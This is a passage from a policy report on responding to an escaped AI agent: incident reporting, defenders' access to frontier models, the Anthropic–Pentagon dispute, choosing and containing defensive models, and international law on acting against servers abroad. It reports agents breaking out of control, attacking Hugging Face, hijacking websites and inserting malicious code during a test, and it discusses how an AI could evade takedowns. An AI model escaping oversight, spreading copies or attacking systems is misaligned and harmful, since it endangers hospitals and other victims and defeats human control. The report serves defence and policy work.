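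Senator Mark Warner has put more emphasis on prevention, and criticises a bipartisan bill for focusing on disclosure after an incident (The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*). With two other Democrats, he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). On 24 September he planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety tests before new models are released (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026). By 1 October a Republican had blocked his AI safety bill (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Testing might prevent some escapes, but the July attack happened during a test, so testing and disclosure cover different failures.

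### Near misses

The best-known case for sharing near misses between competitors comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1976 the US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

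It would be harder to protect AI developers in the same way. There are so few of them that people might recognise a company from an anonymous report. A pilot can decide alone to report a mistake, but a company's report may have to pass through managers and lawyers who see mostly the risks of reporting. The aviation system also helps pilots avoid future accidents, rather than deal with an emergency already under way.

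Reports of near misses could give defenders practice at recognising how agents misbehave. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes an August proposal by more than 120 technology organisations for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and for prompt notice to affected organisations. One security specialist quoted in the article thinks the near-miss reports would be the most valuable part, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails usually attracts no attention.

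A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make some near misses reportable by law, including cases in which serious harm "was prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A July test by the UK AI Security Institute might be an example. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and the project's maintainer, who was not part of the testers' safeguards, rejected it.

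GovAI would require companies to report near misses, including those during training and testing, and would try out legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. That protection could stop plaintiffs and regulators from using the early report as evidence, while leaving them free to prove their case from other records. It should not excuse the conduct that caused the incident, or a careless company could avoid responsibility by reporting it.

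Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, has suggested a pilot programme for countries to share information about near misses, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

### Would a report arrive in time?

The July attack gives a rough idea of when reports would have been due if each law or bill had applied. This assumes that the reporting period began either on 5 July, when responders found that agents controlled OpenAI's package service, or on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

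| Deadline | Due if the clock started on 5 July | Due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (FRONTIER Act, New York) | 8 July | 23 July |
| 5 days (EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 10 July | 25 July |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 12 July | 27 July |
| 15 days (California) | 20 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period had started on 20 July, every deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. If it had started on 5 July, the two shortest deadlines would have fallen before the break-in on 11 July. The event that starts the period therefore matters at least as much as the number of days allowed, which is a good reason to make loss of control reportable before anyone is hurt.

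An official who promptly read a report sent on 8 July could have asked why OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before. The report would not have named Hugging Face, because nobody knew that the agents would go there. The office would also have needed someone on duty who understood the report and could call the right person at OpenAI. Without such a person, even a mandatory report would probably have waited in a queue.

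Reports written for regulators are therefore too slow to be the main warning system. The US guidance of October 2026 recommends telling affected parties directly, but it is voluntary. A law could require a developer to send a short notice to the hosting companies and known victims within hours, with a copy to CISA. The notice would list suspicious accounts, server addresses, stolen credentials and the records to preserve. The developer could explain the cause later, once its engineers had worked it out and its lawyers had reviewed the explanation.

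## Who would have use of the strongest models for the defence?

A hospital that received such a notice would still have to search its own network, and the best tool might be an AI model it is not allowed to use. Developers decide who may use their most capable models and for what, and the US government increasingly influences those decisions. Even a paying customer can be refused, as happened in July when safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the attack records.

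### Forms of access

"Access" can mean anything from a subscription to a file containing the model weights. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Form of access | What it allows in an emergency | Time to arrange | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Reading logs and writing repairs, within the normal safeguards | Minutes | The model may refuse urgent security work |
| Reduced-safeguard access | Studying malicious code; testing one's own systems for weaknesses | Hours for a user the developer has already vetted, otherwise days or weeks | A thief who takes over the account gets a more obliging tool |
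| Early access for government testing | Learning what an unreleased model can do | None if an agreement exists, otherwise probably months | Officials may rely on a model that few people have tried |
| Copy on government computers | Work on secret networks, or when outside connections are down | Weeks or months, unless it is already installed | Thieves have another place to steal the weights from, and the developer can't see misuse |
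| Full transfer of weights | Retraining the model for the task and running as many copies as the hardware allows | Months, unless both sides have prepared | The developer cannot take the weights back |

Reduced-safeguard access would be enough for most victims. They need a model that will examine malicious code without refusing, and they have no use for the weights.

Putting a copy of a model on government computers suits agencies whose networks are cut off from the internet. OpenAI set a precedent in January 2025, when it announced that it would run one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The developer installs a finished model, and the contract limits what officials do with it. A full transfer would let officials change the model itself. It is easiest to justify if the escaped agent has taken over its developer's own systems, because somebody else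 then has to run the developer's models.

### What the testing agreements cover

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and has renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

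Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. Some officials therefore already know how the strongest models behave without their usual refusals, and that knowledge would be valuable in the first hours of an escape.

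However, the agreements are for evaluation and research, and NIST does not mention emergency use. A CAISI evaluator might have access to the right model but still need the developer's permission to use it on a hospital's network. Adding that permission to the agreements now would be much easier than negotiating it during an attack.

Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 also focuses on the period before release. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can let the government use a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

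Another part of the order, closer to emergency defence, directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But it sets out no procedure for an attack under way, and CISA would have to persuade a developer to provide the model.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably resemble evaluations already under way. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

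According to company sources quoted in *White House to meet with top AI companies* (Gold, 2026), it was unclear which part of the government would lead the reviews, and nobody in the White House had the job of dealing with developers. The National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were among those running the effort. A developer that wanted to offer an unreleased model for the defence might have to contact all three.

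Government review can also keep a useful model from defenders. OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after what happened to Anthropic in June. The think tank also fears that officials could secretly favour political allies when they choose trusted partners. In an emergency, publishing who had received a model and why would reduce that danger, though officials might have to leave out some victims' names.

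Britain's AI Security Institute, like CAISI, tests models before release under voluntary arrangements, and in late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude. The institute has priority access to public supercomputers, so it could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, without a developer's help. Its access to the leading closed models is for testing, and it would need the developers' agreement to use them in a defence.

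The European Union's AI Office has more legal power. It can require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. But developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is also their regulator. The power to evaluate a model also does not let officials use it to repair a hospital's computers.

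### Glasswing and Daybreak

The developers' own programmes reach more of the people who would carry out the defence. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give the organisations behind important software a head start on finding flaws, using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

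In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. New members must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. This condition is sensible, because an intruder in a member's network might otherwise use the model too, but it could exclude a small utility with poor security that badly needs help.

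Glasswing is mainly for finding and fixing flaws before an attack. It would still help if an AI escaped, because several of the companies that rent out large amounts of computing power already have a strong model and staff who know how to use it. They would need to know whether Anthropic's terms let them use it to hunt an intruder in a customer's systems as well as to check their own code.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme covers emergencies more directly. OpenAI says its uses include investigating threats and supporting the response to them. The company is spending $1 billion over six months on subsidised access, including for local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The programme's strongest tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is more restricted. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI reserved it for specialised work under controlled conditions, although the company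 had earlier said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI can reproduce known software flaws, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The difference is fairly small, and the test does not measure how well a model follows an intruder through a company's records. A hospital might therefore do almost as well with the ordinary model, provided the model did not refuse the work.

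Joining Daybreak as a partner would be slow during an attack, because the process OpenAI describes includes an application, discussions, and a period of building and checking the product before launch. But the partners include security companies that put OpenAI's models into their own products, so a hospital could get help through a supplier it already uses. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access developers have given them. Before an attack, a responder should find out which requests the model will refuse, and have the phone number of someone who can change its settings at night.

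### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also fail to get access to a model because it disagrees with the developer about terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon thought a private supplier should not decide how the department uses technology it has bought.

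Talks broke down in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. Days later, he designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label previously meant for foreign adversaries, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the government had treated Anthropic first as essential to national security and then as a threat to it.

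Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two laws for the designation. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could keep hidden access to its models after installing them on national security systems. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

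In the Washington case, however, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

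The courts' factual findings conflict less than their rulings do. A developer may be unable to alter a copy of its model on a secret network, yet may have trained the model beforehand to refuse certain tasks. Whatever the Pentagon's motives were in this case, a model that might refuse is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on it in an emergency.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials backed the request, arguing that the ruling could cost the government access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court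 had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

Suppose an escaped AI attacks a cloud company that serves both hospitals and the military. If the ruling stands, the company's engineers could use Claude to defend the hospitals but would need a different model for the Pentagon's machines. Lau and colleagues write that the White House went on working with Anthropic and that the National Security Agency reportedly kept Mythos under a limited waiver, but responders who don't know about such a waiver can't rely on it.

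The dispute could also recur with another developer. In a memorandum signed in June, Trump told agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools.

One of the two disputed uses might arise during a defence. A nationwide search of private computers for dormant copies could involve reading many Americans' files, which Anthropic might reasonably call mass surveillance. The two sides could sign a narrow emergency agreement without settling their larger dispute. It could limit the search to traces of the escaped AI, require officials to delete everything else they collected, and expire after a few weeks.

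### Choosing a model to trust

If Firm A's agent escaped, the most familiar tool for studying it would be another of Firm A's models. The firm's engineers know how that family of models behaves, and a closely related model might be good at predicting what the agent would do next. But that model may also share the agent's faults. OpenAI treated this as a serious risk in July, when it shut down the whole family of models behind the attack. That would have left it with none of those models to use in its own defence.

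Firm B's model is less likely to have the same faults, but it may still share some of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Answering test questions is very different from searching a network, but the result is a reason not to assume that two firms' best models will make unrelated mistakes.

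A weaker model can still be the better second opinion. Imagine 100 hidden copies of an escaped AI:

| Search | Copies found by each model | Copies both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two of Firm A's models, whose mistakes mostly overlap | 90 and 90 | 8 |
| One of Firm A's models and Firm B's, with independent mistakes | 90 and 80 | 2 |

Firm B's model finds fewer copies by itself, but it finds most of those that Firm A's model missed. However, using both raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 clean machines and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag about 199, compared with 100 for either alone. Somebody has to check those machines before anyone switches them off, because a hospital may need one of them.

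A lead authority would want to know where a model's weights came from before relying on it. The developer should be able to show that the weights match a copy saved before the incident, and that the escaped AI could not have altered that copy or the model's training data. Records kept by another company would be better evidence than the developer's own.

The authority would also want a trial on a realistic task. Defenders could plant harmless traces in an isolated copy of a network, then count how many the model finds and how often it raises a false alarm. This might take a few hours, so it would be better to test several models when there is no emergency. The trial should include requests the model might refuse, since a refusal halfway through a repair could be as damaging as a mistake.

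A model that is good at the task may still ignore limits. CAISI and the AI Security Institute may already have evidence from earlier tests about whether the model goes beyond its instructions. It could start by reading copies of the records and suggesting actions for a person to carry out. Once its suggestions had proved reliable, its operators could let it act on low-risk machines. They should be able to switch it off without its developer's help, and should keep their own records of what it does.

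Defenders would need to isolate the defensive model from whatever the escaped AI left behind, such as the keys that a second OpenAI model picked up in July. The defensive model has to read the intruder's files, so it should not also hold the passwords to the systems it is defending.

Firms will have their own reasons for recommending a model. Firm A may play down a fault that the escaped agent shares with its products, while Firm B may want to show that its model can repair the damage a competitor caused. People who work for neither firm should therefore run the trials.

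### Sharing out computing power

Permission to use a model is little help if the servers that run it are full. In a large attack, thousands of organisations might want the same few models at once, while defenders were switching off some of the data centres that run them. Customers with reserved capacity would probably get access while small ones waited. Daybreak's subsidies would pay a small utility's bill but would not add server capacity.

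The best way to divide a model's time among defenders depends on the job. Suppose they have 100 hours to search two hosting companies for copies of the escaped AI. Fifty hours give an 80% chance of finding every copy at one company, and 100 hours give a 95% chance. If they spend all 100 hours at one company, copies at the other may survive. If they split the hours equally, they have a 64% chance of clearing both. For a job where only the best result matters, such as developing a detection method, it could make sense to give one good team most of the hours.

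Twenty-five hours at each of the four companies might be too little to find much. It could be better to shut down suspicious servers at the two companies where this would do little harm, and save the model's time for those that host hospital systems, where a shutdown would hurt people.

A developer should not decide alone who gets to use its strongest models first, because it would be tempted to favour its biggest customers. A joint cell of firms and agencies, set up to compare evidence, would be better placed to set priorities. Developers could free up computing capacity for the defence by pausing training runs and limiting casual use for a few days. A government could also use its existing emergency powers to get priority, if it acts before a queue for access forms.

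### Smaller states and open-weight models

Most countries have no frontier developer, so their defenders' access to the strongest models depends on decisions made in other countries. RUSI concludes from the June order against Anthropic that users in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chooses.

Glasswing puts some foreign organisations in a better position. Its June expansion covered more than 15 countries, including India, Japan, France and Canada, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and NATO had joined. But Anthropic gives access to individual organisations rather than whole countries, so a bank in one of these countries might have the model while the government's response team did not.

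Small states could arrange access together. A regional response centre could get its staff vetted once and help whichever member was under attack, which would be cheaper than a separate arrangement for every ministry and utility. The centre's contract with the developer should say whether access continues during an American export restriction, although the US government might order the developer to break that promise.

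Defenders without access to closed models can use open-weight ones, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. No foreign government or developer can switch off a copy that a country already has, and victims' records need not leave the country. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to lead more countries to use open-weight ones. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

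According to RUSI, open-weight models are getting closer to the best closed ones on security tests but still lag in the most difficult work on exploiting flaws. This lag matters more for discovering an unknown flaw that an escaped AI is using than for reading attack records, so a country can begin its defence without waiting for the strongest model.

Defenders should prepare an open-weight fallback before an emergency. A large model requires expensive hardware and people who can keep it running, and a small hospital is unlikely to have either. Defenders should also check the weights and test the model in advance, since anybody can publish an altered version. An escaped AI could download the same weights and practise against the model, so it would be unwise to rely on one open-weight model to guard every important system in a country.

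## May one state act against an AI running on computers in another?

International law usually requires a government to get permission before it interferes with computers in another country, even if one of them is hosting an escaped AI. Without that permission, a country may have no right to use even a good defensive model on a server across the border.

Suppose Firm A is American, and its escaped agent is attacking US hospitals from rented servers in Canada, France and Russia. Canada agrees to a takedown the same day. France is willing, but its prosecutors and courts need time. Russia refuses because it suspects a trick. American officials think they could break into all three servers over the internet.

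Canada is the easy case, because an act that would otherwise violate a state's rights is lawful if the state consents to it and the act stays within the terms of that consent. If Canada lets the Americans delete the agent from one server, they still may not search the files of the hosting company's other customers.

### What sovereignty protects

Sovereignty gives a state the exclusive right to govern its own territory, including the computers on it. Other states have a duty to respect that right, but private companies do not. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) mentions that OpenAI agents also hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board. There is no sign that a government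 directed the agents, so the United States probably did not violate Australian or German sovereignty. It could not make that argument if a US agency deliberately broke into a French server.

The best-known guide to this area is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international lawyers set out how they thought existing law applied to cyber operations. It does not bind any state. Under the manual, a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over its governmental functions. Deleting an agent might leave the French server working normally, which would make the first argument weak. But policing is a governmental function. The manual's commentary treats it as a violation to take over a botnet's control servers abroad to collect evidence without the host state's consent. (A botnet is a network of infected computers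 that criminals control from a distance.)

Governments disagree about how much interference it takes to violate sovereignty. The table follows the account in Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

| Position | Who takes it | What it means for deleting the agent without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a violation | France, the African Union | Unlawful as soon as the Americans get in |
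| Some access is too minor to count | The Tallinn Manual, Japan, most Western states | Unlawful if it damages the server, stops it working or interferes with governmental functions |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | Unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention |
| No clear position | The United States | Possibly unlawful "in certain circumstances" |

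Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French view. He also argues that the American position gives the United States more freedom to operate in foreign networks but leaves its own AI systems with less legal protection. If American officials can delete a program from a server near Moscow without breaking any rule, Russian officials can do the same in Virginia.

### The host state's duty to act

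In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. But the court also ruled against Britain for later sweeping the mines without Albania's permission. If the Americans removed the agent from the Russian server, they would be in much the same position as Britain.

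Albania's duty did not depend on who had laid the mines, so the same principle could apply to an AI that no state directed. Verfassungsblog (2024) suggests applying this principle when a rogue autonomous system's actions are hard to attribute to a state. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues from human rights law that a state's duty to protect life extends to a rogue AI and to threats that cross its borders.

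The duty depends on what the host state knows, so a warning matters legally as well as practically. Once Russia has good evidence about the server, it can no longer plead ignorance. It must then take reasonable steps, but they need not succeed. The United States may owe a duty too, because Firm A built the agent there. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed on their territory.

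France, Germany and Japan accept that states have a binding duty of this kind in cyberspace, but in 2021 the United States and Britain said that state practice had not yet established one. If the United States accused Russia of breaching this duty, it would be relying on a rule it has declined to recognise.

If Russia did break such a rule, the United States might be able to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state uses to make the responsible state obey the law again. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) explains that countermeasures also require conduct attributable to a state. If nobody directed the AI, the United States would have to base its countermeasures on Russia's failure to deal with it. It could not make that argument against France, which is doing what it reasonably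 can.

A countermeasure against Russia would also not excuse harm to a country that had done nothing wrong. If the Americans shut down a data centre that carried Kazakhstan's internet traffic, they would need a separate justification for the effect on Kazakhstan. Schaller notes that cyber defences often have such side effects, and the last resorts Vermeer examines would have them almost everywhere.

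In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a worked example from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, a victim state gets no cooperation and breaks into the suspected state's networks. Only then does it discover that the other state's military personnel took part in some of the attacks. A similar discovery on the Russian server would make the American case much stronger, but breaking in on the assumption that there was such evidence to find would be reckless.

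### Could the United States claim self-defence?

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. Most cyberattacks are not serious enough to count as one, though a deadly attack like the one in RAND's exercise might be.

Schaller accepts that the attacker need not be a state, but the International Court of Justice has been more doubtful. The United States claims a right to act in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop an attack from its territory, and relied on this argument when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many governments have not accepted the argument.

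Even the American view does not clearly cover an escaped AI. Islamic State was a group of people who intended their attacks. If nobody intended the attack on the hospitals, Russia could argue that it was closer to an industrial accident, which does not give the victim a right of self-defence. No international court has decided the question. In any case, the Americans need only delete a program, and calling this self-defence would suggest they thought they were in an armed conflict.

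### The plea of necessity

Necessity is a better fit, because it does not require anybody to have broken the law. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which a UN body of lawyers completed in 2001, sets four main conditions:

- A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest.
- The act is the only way to protect that interest.
- The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected states or of the international community.
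- The state invoking necessity did not contribute to the situation.

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects eight governments' positions on pleading necessity in cyberspace. Norway says that an injured state may, under certain conditions, disrupt an unlawful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. Germany would allow a state to act before it has established where the attack came from. The Netherlands counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests, and gives the loss of almost the entire internet as an example of serious enough harm. Sweden stresses that the plea will rarely succeed.

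The attack on the hospitals would probably meet the first condition if patients were in danger, but the second is harder to meet. Schaller notes that an alternative counts even if it is more expensive or less convenient. If the hospitals could block the French server's traffic until a judge in Paris approved the takedown, the Americans would have to wait. Their case would be stronger in Russia, where waiting would achieve nothing. Even there, deleting one copy would not protect the hospitals if others could continue the attack. The Americans would need to show that the Russian server was essential to the attack, or arrange to shut down the other servers at the same time.

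The fourth condition could prevent the United States from pleading necessity. It rules out the plea only if the state's own contribution was substantial, and a government is not automatically responsible for a company's carelessness. But Russia would have a good argument against the plea if American officials had known that Firm A's safeguards were weak and done nothing. If the same agent were also attacking hospitals in Australia, the Australian government would be in a better position to plead necessity.

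The closest precedent may be an oil spill. In 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn what was left, and no government protested. But the ship was in international waters, while Firm A's agent runs on computers in another country. Two years later, governments agreed a treaty allowing coastal states to intervene against ships that threaten serious oil pollution, so they no longer had to rely on a general plea.

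Arimatsu and Schmitt consider necessity a more defensible basis than countermeasures or self-defence in many serious cyber incidents (*The plea of necessity*, 2021). Schaller worries that governments will abuse it because they can invoke it against a state that has done nothing wrong. He also finds little historical evidence that states weighed other countries' interests before acting, and he knew of no state that had yet relied on necessity in a cyber incident. His concern is a good reason to keep the operation small, since deleting one agent from one server would be much easier to defend than switching off a Russian data centre.

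### Asking for help through the courts

The ordinary way to get help from France is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities formally ask another's to collect evidence. An American prosecutor would draft a request and the Justice Department would send it to the French authorities. A magistrate would check it against French law before the police went to the hosting company, and the evidence would then return through the same offices. In 2014, the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime found that replies typically took 6 to 24 months.

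The 2001 convention has some faster tools. Its members keep 24-hour contact points, and a member preparing a full request for a server's data can ask another to preserve that data for at least 60 days. Investigators may also obtain stored data directly from abroad if someone with the legal authority to disclose it agrees. A later protocol adds emergency assistance when someone's life or safety is at risk, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

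These tools are mainly for collecting evidence of crimes. A preserved copy of the French server's data would help investigators, but the agent could keep running. If the escape was accidental, there might be no crime to investigate, which is also a problem for an FBI warrant. Russia has not joined the convention, so the Americans would have to use other channels there.

### Two botnets

Police have taken down malicious networks in many countries at once. In January 2021, they took down Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold criminals access to infected computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight participating countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. German and Dutch investigators led the operation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous'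 malware* (2021), while the European Union's police and judicial agencies coordinated it.

ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the network, which used several hundred servers. On 26 January they struck together, instead of moving against each server as they found it. SC Media reported that the number of main control servers one security company could see fell from more than 100 to zero in a very short time.

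The company Team Cymru helped block parts of the Emotet botnet that the authorities could not legally seize, according to SC Media. The FBI identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* describes how police replaced the malware on the control servers with files that stopped infected computers from communicating with the botnet. German police then had the malware removed from victims' computers in April. But in November, criminals used another botnet to install a new version of Emotet, which began to spread again.

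France handled PlugX, the spying program that the FBI later deleted from American computers, more cautiously. A French security company, Sekoia, had taken over an internet address that infected machines around the world were contacting. It could have sent them all a command to delete the program, but it let each country decide, which respected their sovereignty but left many machines infected. By the end of 2024, 34 countries had asked for data about infections on their territory, 22 had shown interest in the clean-up and about ten had taken part.

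An AI that adapts would be harder to deal with than either program. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) notes that Emotet changed its code to avoid detection. But the infected computers still ran commands from whoever controlled its servers. An escaped AI might have no central server to seize, and it could ignore a command to delete itself. It might also notice the investigators during two years of mapping and move elsewhere.

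Acting at the same moment would matter even more against an escaped AI. Emotet's operators were people who needed time to rebuild after a partial takedown, while an AI on one remaining server could start making new copies immediately. But if eight countries each had a 90% chance of acting within the agreed hour, and their delays were independent, the chance that all eight would do so would be only 43%.

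### When a defence looks like an attack

Suppose the Americans enter the Russian server without permission. The data centre's engineers see an intruder with administrator access stopping programs and deleting files, which is also how a destructive cyberattack might begin. They trace it to a US military agency. Their government has already dismissed the warning about an escaped AI as a trick, and the intrusion seems to confirm its suspicion. If the agent damages other Russian machines while trying to survive, the Russian government will probably blame the United States for that too.

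Advance notice would help only if hostile intruders were unlikely to send it too. Russian officials might, for example, think that one in ten American intrusions of this kind is a genuine attempt to remove an AI and that the rest are hostile. If they expected notice before 90% of the genuine attempts and, as cover, before 30% of the hostile ones, a notice would raise their estimate that the operation is genuine from 10% to only 25%.

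Suppose the notice also lets Russian engineers look for the agent themselves. If they would find convincing traces in 90% of genuine cases and only 3% of hostile ones, finding them would raise the estimated probability that the case is genuine from 25% to about 91%. The Americans should therefore share evidence that Russia can check on its own machines, even if this reveals something about how they found the agent.

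A defensive AI could cause an incident that nobody ordered. In EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks what would happen if a state's defensive system interfered with another state's sovereignty without its operators' knowledge. For example, an American system with permission to search the Canadian server might follow the agent to one in Kazakhstan. The International Law Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so the United States might be responsible for the intrusion even if no official knew about it. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* finds that autonomy makes unintended violations more likely. The system's operators should limit it to a list of approved machines and make it stop at the border until a person has permission to continue.

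### Consent given in advance

Governments could avoid much of the delay by agreeing beforehand what others may do on their territory. A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia is a useful precedent. It lets either country ask to board a ship flying the other's flag if it suspects the ship of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If the flag state does not answer within two hours, the other may board.

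A similar agreement on escaped AIs could let American officials isolate the French server two hours after asking, unless France objected. It should specify which machines the American officials may touch, forbid them to keep unrelated data, and require them to give French officials a full record of what they did. The server's owner should receive compensation if the warning was wrong. France might also have to change its law, because its consent would settle a dispute between the two governments but would not remove the hosting company's rights in a French court.

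Treating silence as consent would be riskier than it is at sea. If the agent had disrupted France's communications, French officials might never see the request or might be unable to object. An AI might also forge a request to trick defenders into switching off a server they needed. The two governments could require confirmation through a separate line and, if no reply comes, allow only reversible steps, such as disconnecting a machine. Deleting data would still require explicit consent.

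The arrangement would also have to be reciprocal. France would probably want the same right to act on a server in Virginia, and Congress might find that hard to accept. Smaller countries could worry that permission to hunt for AIs would be used for spying. Schaller's proposal for a multilateral framework with agreed procedures could help, since a small country would have more influence in a group than in one-on-one talks with the United States.

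Russia is unlikely to give the United States standing permission to enter its computers. It might be more willing to promise that its own engineers would isolate a suspicious server within a few hours of receiving evidence, and send back proof that they had done so.

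## How would governments warn and assist one another?

A promise to isolate a suspicious server is useful only if evidence about the server reaches someone who can isolate it. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel that could carry such evidence, but by mid-November neither had published rules for using it. Allied governments already warn one another about ordinary cyberattacks and sometimes send help, but they don't appear to have a shared procedure for an escaped AI.

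### The September agreement

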